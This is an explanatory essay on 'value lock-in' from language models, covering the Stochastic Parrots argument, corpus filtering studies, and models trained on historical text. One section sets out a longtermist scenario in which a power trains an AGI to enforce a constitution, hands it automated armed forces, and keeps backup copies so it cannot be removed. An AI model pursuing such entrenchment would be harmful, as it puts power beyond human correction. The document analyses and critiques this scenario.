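# Value lock-in from large language models and the case for research beyond ever larger models

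## The claim that language models fix older values in place

In writing about language models, value lock-in means that technology relying on such models makes the values of one time or group harder to change. The best-known statement of the idea is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the costs and risks of ever larger models. They argued that social movements change norms partly by changing words, and that technology built on older text can work against such changes. They called this danger "value-lock".

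### What a language model is

A language model is a system that learns to predict pieces of text and can produce text by repeated prediction. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the opening of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the model's probability for a whole text of *n* tokens:

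P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Claude Shannon proposed the idea of language models in the 1940s, and by the early 1980s engineers were using them in speech recognisers. The older models usually processed five or fewer preceding words. The transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process much longer stretches of text, and its results kept improving as developers made it larger.

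A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to turn an input into a prediction. It learns from a body of text called its training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer's software goes through the corpus and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which Bender and Gebru had very much in mind, has 175 billion parameters and a corpus of 570 gigabytes, about 7 percent of it in languages other than English. BERT, the Google model they list for 2019, has 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 therefore has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT and learned from about 35 times as much text.

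Developers now follow pretraining with post-training, in which they use examples, ratings or written principles to shape how the model answers. The original GPT-3 had only been pretrained, which affects how the 2021 argument applies today. Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training corpus contains little or no text. A corpus that ended in the summer of 2017 would contain almost nothing about the spread of the MeToo movement that October.

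Language models learn values from text because word choices express them. Bender and colleagues give "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal immigrants" as an example of openly contested framings, which are word choices that present an issue as a certain kind of problem with a certain cause. Suppose a training corpus holds ten years of text in equal yearly amounts, and writers choose between an older and a newer phrase for the same issue. For nine years they use the older phrase 95 percent of the time, and in the tenth, after a campaign, they use each phrase equally often. The older phrase then accounts for 90.5 percent of uses in the corpus. Without cues from context, a model that predicts this corpus well will give the newer phrase a probability of roughly one in ten, although it makes up half of current usage. A prompt that mentions a recent date or already uses the campaign's vocabulary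 makes the newer phrase more likely.

### The "value-lock" passage

Many people heard of the paper before they could read it. In late November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several team members, according to Simonite (2021), *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru protested in an email to colleagues that the order came without any discussion, and on December 2 she announced that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that she had resigned, that the paper had come in for review a day before its deadline, and that it ignored recent work on efficient models and on reducing bias. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both her email and his in full. By December 15 more than 2,600 Google employees and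 4,300 others had signed a petition against what they regarded as a dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The published version credits seven authors, but some removed their names because their employer required it, and Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Section 4.2 of the paper, on value lock, starts from the sociology of protest. Bender and colleagues write that social movements use language strategically to unsettle dominant narratives and draw attention to neglected points of view, which produces new norms and new ways of communicating. Methods that rely on language models then run the risk that "the LM-reliant technology reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". To reify an understanding is to treat something that people made, and could remake, as a fixed fact. The wording covers any search engine, filter or translation system that contains a language model,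 as well as chatbots, which barely figure in the paper.

Bender and colleagues' main example is Black Lives Matter on Wikipedia, which Marlon Twyman, Brian Keegan and Aaron Shaw studied in 2017. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people and wrote the articles sooner after the event. They also returned to earlier cases while writing up new ones, connecting separate deaths into one story. Bender and colleagues use the study to show that movements change the text models learn from. But it is an awkward example for a claim that models fix values in place, because Wikipedia's editors kept up with the movement fairly well. Only the copy of Wikipedia inside a training corpus falls behind, until somebody takes a new one.

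"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also notes that some movements leave little text behind, a gap that newer training data would not fill. News outlets tend to ignore peaceful protest and report dramatic or violent protest, nearly always critically, and coverage can distort events that challenge state power. A corpus that includes this coverage will misrepresent the movements, however recent it is.

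Bender and colleagues expect new framings to reach a model incompletely or get "lost in the big-ness of data", especially where developers do not keep updating the corpus. In the invented figures above, for example, one year of changed usage hardly registers against nine years of the old. Bender and colleagues doubt that even large corporations could afford to retrain their biggest models fully and often enough to keep pace. They see fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text, as a possible cheaper remedy. But somebody would have to find text that captures the new framings, and a way to test whether the model had picked up what those framings contest.

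A neighbouring section uses MeToo to show a slightly different way for values to get stuck. The movement changed ideas of what counts as sexually inappropriate behaviour, and men and women differ significantly in what they judge to be harassment online. Any company that writes a definition of "inappropriate" into software therefore sides with some views against others, whether or not it means to. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), which summarises the draft, reports that a model may fail both to produce language in line with new norms and to interpret such language when people write it.

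The same mechanism could also preserve inclusive values, although the claim warns only about "older, less-inclusive" understandings and its examples are movements for inclusion. If a corpus dates from a period of liberal norms and society then turns against them, a model trained on that corpus will lag in the same way and hinder people who want those norms rolled back. Readers who support inclusion may welcome that. But measuring lag cannot show by itself that models hold back progress, because that also requires a separate argument that the newer values are better.

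### The argument in five links

Bender and colleagues never set their reasoning out as a chain, and one part of it comes from a later section on the harms of synthetic text. Put in order, it has five links:

1. The training corpus overrepresents dominant views, because some groups write much more of the web than others and because collection and filtering thin out the rest.
2. The corpus stands still while norms move.
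3. The deployed model still carries the values of its corpus, both in the text it generates and in the decisions it feeds into when it serves as part of a classifier or a search engine.
4. People who use the output take up those values, and the output enters the corpora of later models.
5. Movements that depend on new language find it harder to change norms.

Links 1 and 2 are to some extent alternatives, because a corpus can be outdated without being unbalanced, or the reverse, and either fault is enough for link 3 to apply. Link 3 is indispensable. If developers can reliably change a model's values after pretraining, the contents of the corpus matter much less, and the question becomes which values the developers put in.

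Link 4 distinguishes lock-in from mere lag. A printed dictionary also trails usage by some years, but few people would say that it locks in a society's values. Lock-in requires the lag to influence the people whose norms are changing. Bender and colleagues describe two routes for this. Generated text gives readers stereotypes or reinforces ones they already hold, and once the text is on the web, it goes into the next training corpus. Together, these routes create a feedback loop in which models learn from people, influence them, and learn again from the people they influenced.

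Link 5 can also happen without link 4. Suppose a platform filters posts with a classifier built on an old model, and a minority has reclaimed a word that the classifier still treats as a slur. The platform removes the posts, and the movement loses some of its audience even though no reader has adopted an older value. The paper comes close to this case when it notes that the harm from biased classifiers is largely invisible to both the people who run them and the people they sort.

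The paper argues that value lock-in is a risk but does not measure it. Its wording is cautious throughout: methods "run the risk", framings "stand to be" lost, and frequent retraining "likely isn't feasible". For link 1 it cites surveys of who uses and writes particular websites, and for link 3 a fair number of experiments in which models of the time reproduced stereotypes. The value-lock passage itself rests on studies of Wikipedia, of the stories that movements tell and of press coverage of protest, none of which examined a language model. Nobody had yet compared a model's values with a society's at two points in time, or looked for a movement that a model had slowed. This was hardly a failing in 2021, when few people outside research were using such models to write. Links 4 and 5 are therefore forecasts, and the estimate of retraining costs behind link 2 is a judgement about the economics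 of the time.

Dean's complaint about neglected research on bias also bears on link 3. If methods for reducing bias worked well enough, a model would not have to carry forward the values in its corpus. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention some of that research and held that the efforts so far had not been enough.

### Lock-in as foreclosed progress

Later in 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, included the claim in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which sorts 21 risks into six areas. The paper covers lock-in under the heading "Value lock-in forecloses societal progress over time". This is part of its discussion of "exclusionary norms", the risk that a model will treat some people as outside the normal case, for instance by defining a family as a married man and woman with children.

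Weidinger and colleagues warn that a model that learns from the language of one moment may enshrine that moment's temporary norms "without the capacity to update the technology as society develops". They borrow the theorist Donna Haraway's phrase "frozen moments" for arrangements that a society sets into its technology. For example, English speakers once called any doctor or lawyer "he" by default and now use "he", "she" or "they"; the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made the singular "they" its word of the year for 2019. "Queer" was a slur before the people it targeted reclaimed it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model fixed before such a change could make it harder to reclaim a term or devise a more inclusive one, and that, depending on how people apply the model, it "may even impede social movements".

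They also describe a technical step that the 2021 passage lacks. Many systems of the time always chose the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random according to its probability. The newer phrase in the invented corpus above has a one in ten chance, so without helpful context these systems would never produce it, and the majority usage would become the only one in the output. Software that samples from the probabilities avoids this, so the effect depends on a setting that developers can change.

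Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments by Angeliki Lazaridou and others, who found that transformer models are worse at predicting text from a later period than their training data. Making the model larger did not help, but training it further on newer text did. This supports link 2 for prediction, but it is weaker evidence about values, because a model can mispredict new names and events while its moral vocabulary is still current. The catalogue labels exclusionary norms an "observed risk", but the observed cases are of problems other than lock-in, such as software that could match a name only to "he" or "she" and face-recognition tools that assumed two genders. Lock-in is listed below them under "additional considerations", with no observed case.

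This restatement is easier to test than the original and perhaps easier to answer. Weidinger and colleagues say that a model must be "continually updated" unless its purpose is to represent one community at one time. On their account, a developer who updates the model removes most of the problem. Bender and colleagues would be slower to agree, given their point that the press ignores or distorts some movements.

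### The longtermist sense of lock-in

"Value lock-in" has another meaning in philosophy that is easily confused with this one. Longtermists, who hold that influencing the very long-run future is a moral priority of our time, use the term for a state in which nobody can change the values that determine that future any longer. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it in roughly those terms. The philosopher William MacAskill made the idea widely known in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares history to molten glass that can be shaped now but may cool and set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, identifies the contentious premises, including that society is fairly plastic at present and that history tends to run from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

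The technology that would fix values in place is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes the steps, following an earlier analysis by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In this scenario, a dominant country, company or alliance wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of the police and armed forces, which are by then largely automated. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. When later systems take over the work and go on learning, it reloads the original to check that they have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The constitution would still be enforced after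 the deaths of its founders, though death has always ended reigns and made way for new generations.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define values as locked in globally at a certain time if, before then, many different values could have ended up guiding powerful actors, but afterward only a much smaller set has any real chance of doing so. This does not require everything to stop changing. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, in which early events shape later ones.

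The economist Robin Hanson doubts the mechanism. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book on Overcoming Bias, he objects that long life does not make values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlast any person, yet their values still change, and software that could in principle run forever in practice decays and gets rewritten. Hanson argues that values would freeze only if one power kept its own values steady and also imposed them everywhere, which seems possible only if one system's abilities grew very suddenly. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to hold off lock-in while humanity deliberates could itself cause it.

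In both senses, people store the values of a particular time in a machine that they can copy easily, and the machine then narrows what later people are likely to value. Both would mean a loss of moral progress, assuming that present values contain mistakes. The mechanisms have little in common. For Bender and colleagues, the cause is the frequency of phrases in the training text, and no one needs to intend the result. The people involved are web users, the companies that collect their writing, and the readers of the model's output. MacAskill's central case requires a ruler or a government with a purpose and the force to carry it out. Value-lock in the 2021 sense lasts as long as a model stays in use, plus whatever the feedback loop passes on to its successors. Bender and colleagues put no figure on that, and their mention of fine-tuning shows that they did not think it permanent. MacAskill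 is concerned with effects that persist for a good part of civilisation's whole future, possibly millions of years.

The two claims come closest in MacAskill's discussion of designed beings. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether morality works in a similar way, and whether people who can choose the preferences of their successors, most of them probably AI systems, will "entrench the prevailing moral norms of the time". This would not require a dictator, and the worry that new minds will be formed too closely on old opinions is recognisably the one from 2021. Still, evidence about one claim settles little about the other. If companies retrained their models on fresh and well-chosen text every month, links 1 and 2 would be weakened, but MacAskill's argument would be unaffected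 because it depends on who holds power over much more capable systems. Weidinger and colleagues made the same distinction when they excluded every risk that depends on superintelligence from their catalogue.

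## Whether more web text brings more diverse views

The argument about value lock-in begins with the claim that a training corpus overrepresents dominant views, meaning the outlook of the groups with the most power in a society. Bender and colleagues argue that collecting more web text does not correct this, even though the web is huge and nearly anyone can write on it. They say that text from marginalized people is lost at four points between the writer and the corpus, and that a larger collection repeats the same losses.

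### Four steps from writer to corpus

Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to have internet access, so they write more of the web text that a crawler can find.

Writers then have to stay on the platforms that developers collect text from. OpenAI built the corpus of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. Bender and colleagues partly attribute these imbalances to harassment and moderation, and cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. The percentages alone do not show this, since people may have gone elsewhere for other reasons, but their absence affects the corpus in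 the same way whatever the reason.

The next step is the crawl. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, with two to three billion addresses in each monthly snapshot according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). That is still a "very, very small" part of the web, as the archive's main crawl engineer told Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. The crawler therefore needs an order of priority, and it ranks sites by a measure called harmonic centrality:

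H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other sites *y*, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A site that many others link to directly gets a high score. Bender and colleagues give the example of a community of older bloggers in the US and UK who write about age discrimination. Their blogs are likely to score low because other blogs have more links.

In the Common Crawl Foundation study *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated crawls with a limited budget and found that ranking sites by centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (address endings such as .com or .br) compared with random order. However, Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented by page count, because the crawler is designed not to overload their servers. Volunteers have also given Common Crawl more than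 4,700 new starting addresses in languages other than English since October 2024, a small number compared with billions of pages.

Finally, developers filter the crawled text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit. For C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, Google dropped any page containing a word from a public list of about 400, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues point out that filtering with such a list also removes pages from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, including text that uses reclaimed slurs in a positive way.

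Modest losses can add up. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a population of one million, everyone writes one page, and the group does somewhat worse than everyone else at each step.

| Step | Group members who get through | Others who get through | Group's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | – | – | 10.0% |
| Internet access | 70% | 90% | 8.0% |
| Staying on a platform | 60% | 80% | 6.1% |
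| Being crawled | 50% | 70% | 4.4% |
| Surviving the filters | 60% | 80% | 3.4% |

The group ends up with a third of its original share, although its rate never falls below 70 percent of everyone else's. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of the group's pages to other pages. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each step multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates:

1/9 × (0.70/0.90) × (0.60/0.80) × (0.50/0.70) × (0.60/0.80) ≈ 0.035

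The size of the corpus does not appear in this product. With one page per person, the corpus holds 375,480 pages, of which 12,600, or 3.4 percent, come from the group. With ten pages per person, it holds 3,754,800 pages, of which 126,000, still 3.4 percent, come from the group.

This result holds only if the developer draws the larger corpus in the same way as the smaller one. A developer who enlarges a corpus by going further down the crawler's ranking or loosening a filter changes the rates in the table, so the group's share can rise or fall.

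### Tests on older corpora

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4, built from an April 2019 web crawl, with a version made without the word list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents and about a fifth of all tokens. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of those documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity.

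Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect with a classifier built from 60 million tweets. The word list removed 42 percent of the documents labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned. These labels are rough. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. So some of what the list removed was probably spam, and the share of actual speakers' writing it removed could be larger or smaller than 42 percent.

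The word list also explains only a small part of the scarcity. Deas and colleagues found that texts with the African American label made up 0.11 percent of C4 before the list was applied and just under 0.08 percent after, so most of the scarcity came from earlier steps. Some of it may reflect how people write online rather than exclusion, because many speakers switch to mainstream English when they write a web page. A count of dialect can therefore miss people whose views are in the corpus in mainstream English.

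Some filters, such as the one for GPT-3, are learned rather than based on word lists. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they matched to census data by postal code. Schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas got higher average scores. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the urban share of the population was 14 points higher.

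Together, the study's coefficients imply that a school in a fully urban area where 60 percent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural area where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the factors combined account for only 14 percent of the variation among schools. Public schools also scored slightly higher than private ones.

Subject matter affected scores far more than location did. Opinion pieces wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 points higher than those about food. Accuracy had little effect, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones.

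In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to ten filters and 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to work out who ran it and where. The filters that check whether a page is in English tended to give low scores to English-language sites from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because such pages mix languages or contain local names. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on quality. Other results fit the 2021 account badly. The filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, and a country's GDP had no significant relation to its scores. Quality filters seem to mostly favour topics that resemble those in their reference texts, and to favour powerful groups only where those groups write about such topics.

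Unlike these studies, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens as a dataset grows, using image captions, in *Into the LAION's Den*. They ran a hate-speech detector on samples of 3.2 million captions from a public LAION dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs and 12.8 million captions from another of 2 billion. The share of captions flagged rose from 0.298 to 0.344 percent. The relative increase was about 12 percent even on a cautious estimate, which compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's.

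So hateful text did not become diluted as the dataset grew. It is less clear whether growth caused the increase, because LAION had also lowered the required similarity score between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. The invented example does not apply here, because the larger dataset was not drawn in the same way. Captions also differ from the articles and posts in a language model's corpus.

### How developers filter now

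All of these figures describe corpora from 2023 or earlier. Many developers have since started relying on classifiers that grade pages. One example is FineWeb, an open English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists FineWeb's steps, which include removing adult sites by web address, keeping only pages that a language detector scores at 0.65 or higher for English, and deleting near-duplicates.

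FineWeb-Edu is a much stricter selection from the same pages. Its makers had Llama 3, a model from Meta, score 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier on the scores and kept pages with at least 3 points, which removed about 92 percent of the original data, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). The scoring instructions, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses, give the third point to text that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". A personal account of discrimination or a call to a demonstration would rarely earn it. The classifier also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, which reversed the classifier's decision on about 7 percent of them and let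 in text that it would otherwise have excluded.

Deas and colleagues counted texts with the African American label in a dozen open corpora. These are some of their figures, with those for the two largest corpora estimated from samples:

| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled African American |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
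| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |

The share does not rise or fall steadily with dataset size. RedPajama and RefinedWeb have the same number of documents, yet RefinedWeb contains 18 times as many of these texts. RedPajama-v2, which has the highest share, went through relatively little filtering. The educational filter used to make FineWeb-Edu cut the share to about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. FineWeb-Edu has five times as many documents as C4 but fewer of these texts, 15,907 against 280,604.

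Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on comparable samples of African American and mainstream text, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American text. They suspect that sources matter more than filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online.

Developers can combine such a strictly filtered corpus with a broader one. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small model for which developers mixed 60 percent FineWeb-Edu with 40 percent DCLM, a corpus with more varied and conversational text. How companies select text for their largest commercial models is mostly unknown. Deas and colleagues had to leave out the corpus of OpenAI's GPT-4o because it is closed.

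Language coverage has changed more since GPT-3, whose training corpus was almost wholly English. English made up 42 percent of a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2025, followed by Russian at 6.5 percent, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). That is a little below the share of websites in English, which W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put at 49.5 percent in August 2026. *FineWeb2* (2025) built a multilingual corpus from the roughly 60 percent of Common Crawl documents that FineWeb's English filter had rejected. Most of the crawled text is therefore not in English, and a nearly all-English corpus results from a developer's choice.

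Including other languages in a dataset does not ensure that they are handled well. Ostendorff found that classifiers trained on English text score other languages inconsistently. The DCLM classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while one from Nvidia's Nemotron project gave non-English sites 0.37 and English sites 0.49. Rules written for English can also fail on other languages. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, shows a good Arabic article that one of C4's filters rejected. Larger datasets do not reliably improve the representation of whole regions either. An audit cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found that data from South America averaged less than 0.2 percent of the datasets it covered, with no sign of improvement in recent years.

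### Share or amount

As a corpus grows, a constant share of it contains more text. At 0.03 percent of 48.6 billion documents, FineWeb would hold about 15 million texts with the African American label, about 50 times as many as C4. A model might learn a way of speaking or a point of view well from that many examples, even if they are a small fraction of the corpus.

Bender and colleagues themselves report a result that supports this. Google trained Multilingual BERT on 104 languages. In four small languages, it did better on three tasks, including labelling parts of speech, than models trained on a comparable amount of text in one language, so the presence of larger languages did not prevent it from learning the small ones. Single-language models generally beat it when developers gave them more data or a better-suited design, which also fits the idea that the amount of data matters. But these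 tests measure linguistic skill, not how fairly a model represents the views of a language's speakers.

More web text probably helps a model describe a group's views when a user asks for them, without making the model more likely to offer those views unprompted. Suppose a group supplies a share *s* of a corpus of *N* documents and frames some issue in its own way. Without a cue, a purely pretrained model will use the group's framing with a probability of about *s*, whatever the size of *N*, as with the older and newer phrases in the earlier ten-year example. If the user asks how members of the group see the issue, the model has to rely on what it learned from the group's *s* × *N* documents, so it should do better as *N* grows. In the invented example, a corpus ten times as large leaves the probability of using the group's framing without a cue at 3.4 percent, but gives the model 126,000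 of the group's pages to learn from instead of 12,600.

A model's default output matters more for value lock-in than the views users can get by asking, at least where developers leave that default unchanged after pretraining, because people who know enough to ask for a neglected view are unlikely to overlook it.

One finding suggests that having plenty of text about a group does not correct a skew in how that text portrays it. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model pretrained on C4 with questions such as which of two people, an Arab or a Jewish woman, was a bad driver. The model tended to pair "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent near "Arab". The model's bias ran in the same direction as these proportions, even though C4 contained 1.2 million such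 words near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues caution that they did not show the text caused the bias.

The amount of text in a dialect can also overstate how much its speakers wrote. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the style. A model trained on more text like this would learn the imitation rather than how native speakers write.

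Much of the other evidence cannot separate the two explanations. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models rank US holidays accurately but do much worse on events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Those regions presumably have both a small share of the corpus and little text in it. *SmolLM2* reports something closer to a controlled test, in which one model was trained on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and another on 350 billion from DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on school-style knowledge and the DCLM model on everyday common sense, which shows that composition matters when size is equal. But when the total is fixed, a group's share and its amount of text rise and fall together.

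An experiment could decide the matter by varying the amount of a group's writing independently of its share of the corpus. Researchers might build one corpus of 10 billion tokens that includes 100 million from the group (1 percent), and two corpora of 100 billion tokens, one with the same 100 million tokens from the group (0.1 percent) and one with a billion (1 percent). They would train a model on each, all with the same number of parameters. Members of the group would judge how the models frame contested issues by default and how well they describe the group's views on request. If the model trained on the small corpus behaves like the one trained on the same 100 million tokens among 100 billion, the amount determines the result, and ever larger crawls will help. If it behaves like the one whose corpus has the same 1 percent, the share determines the result, and developers would have to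 change how they collect and filter text.

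## Fixed training data and changing social values

Even a corpus that represented every group fairly would go out of date, because it ends at its knowledge cutoff while people's views keep changing. Bender and colleagues doubted that developers could retrain their models often enough to keep up with these changes. But the corpus already lags behind current views on the day the developer finishes collecting it, and more frequent retraining does not remove that initial lag.

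### Why a corpus lags behind its own cutoff

Suppose a corpus holds 20 years of text in equal yearly amounts, and everyone adopted a new norm two years before the cutoff. Eighteen of the 20 years come from before the change, so the new norm appears in only 10 percent of the text. If people write 20 percent more every year, recent text counts for more, and the last two years supply 31 percent. For a corpus of *n* years in which the yearly amount grows at a rate *g*, the share that comes from the last *k* years is

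(1 − (1 + g)⁻ᵏ) / (1 − (1 + g)⁻ⁿ)

With equal yearly amounts the share is simply *k*/*n*.

| Years between the change and the cutoff | Share of text with the new norm, equal yearly amounts | Share if the amount grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 5 | 25% | 61% |
| 10 | 50% | 86% |

Actual corpora probably lag more than this. People adopt a norm over years, and an old page that is still online can reappear in every new crawl. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) distinguishes a developer's reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given source runs. The paper reports that the effective cutoff is often earlier, partly because new crawls contain much old text.

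An extreme case is TypewriterLM, a model that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built for historical research (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They chose a cutoff of 1913 because it was the last full year before the First World War. Nearly 98 percent of the model's 54 billion tokens come from books that Harvard's library digitised. Most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so a historian who asked the model about opinion on the eve of the war would get an answer drawn largely from nineteenth-century writing.

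Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models were less accurate on later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a set of Polish historical models, cites 2022 work by Luu and others, who measured the same loss on eight tasks and found that further pretraining on newer text recovered only part of it. The models in the 2021 and 2022 studies are long obsolete, and neither study measured values.

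### Models trained only on historical text

If the date of its training text sets a model's values, a model trained only on old text should express old values. Several groups have built such models. One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

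Developers of historical language models are confident that the models reproduce the values in their training texts. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie "reflects the culture and values" of its texts and can therefore offend. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that models like their Ranke-4B reproduce a period's beliefs and normative judgments more reliably than modern models instructed to role-play, but they give no measurements.

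An experiment on people provides firmer but indirect evidence. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people in the US and UK to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model. Participants had to predict the model's moral verdicts and its reasons for them. The researchers adapted the items from old opinion polls. For example, a 1936 Gallup question became an unfinished sentence about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both, with gaps for a verdict and a reason. Participants could try each item three times and received a score after each attempt.

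Before and after, participants rated how much people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. Talkie's verdicts were apparently worse than present-day readers had expected of 1930, so they must have differed noticeably from current norms.

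The training cutoff may not be the only cause of the difference. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. Talkie is much smaller than GPT-5.5, writes in a different style, and was trained only on text that had made it into print. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay on talkie, observes that the characters talkie invents are mostly well-off, literate people of the kind who published in the nineteenth century, such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen. A printed archive leaves people out much as a web crawl does, so some of the moral views that seem typical of 1930 may have been typical only of people who could publish.

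Modern material has also got into Talkie's training. The model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations, because the filtering missed some later documents. To teach it to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues had one of Anthropic's current Claude models grade its answers, and they concede that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM, accepting an example answer for post-training only if nearly every word in it appeared in a passage from before 1913.

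A better test would compare the moral judgments of talkie and its "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues trained with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on the web corpus FineWeb. They compared the two models on knowledge, numeracy and programming, but nobody has published results for moral judgments. Even such results could not separate the effect of the text's date from the effect of replacing books and newspapers with web pages.

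*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the date. The study further trained copies of finished modern models, including Meta's Llama 3, each on books from a single decade. All the copies of a model share the same pretraining and the same kind of additional text, so they differ mainly in when the books came out. When prompted to depict a chief executive, the 1950s copy of Llama 3 depicted a man 60 percent of the time and a woman 8 percent. The 2010s copy depicted a man 42 percent of the time and a woman 22 percent.

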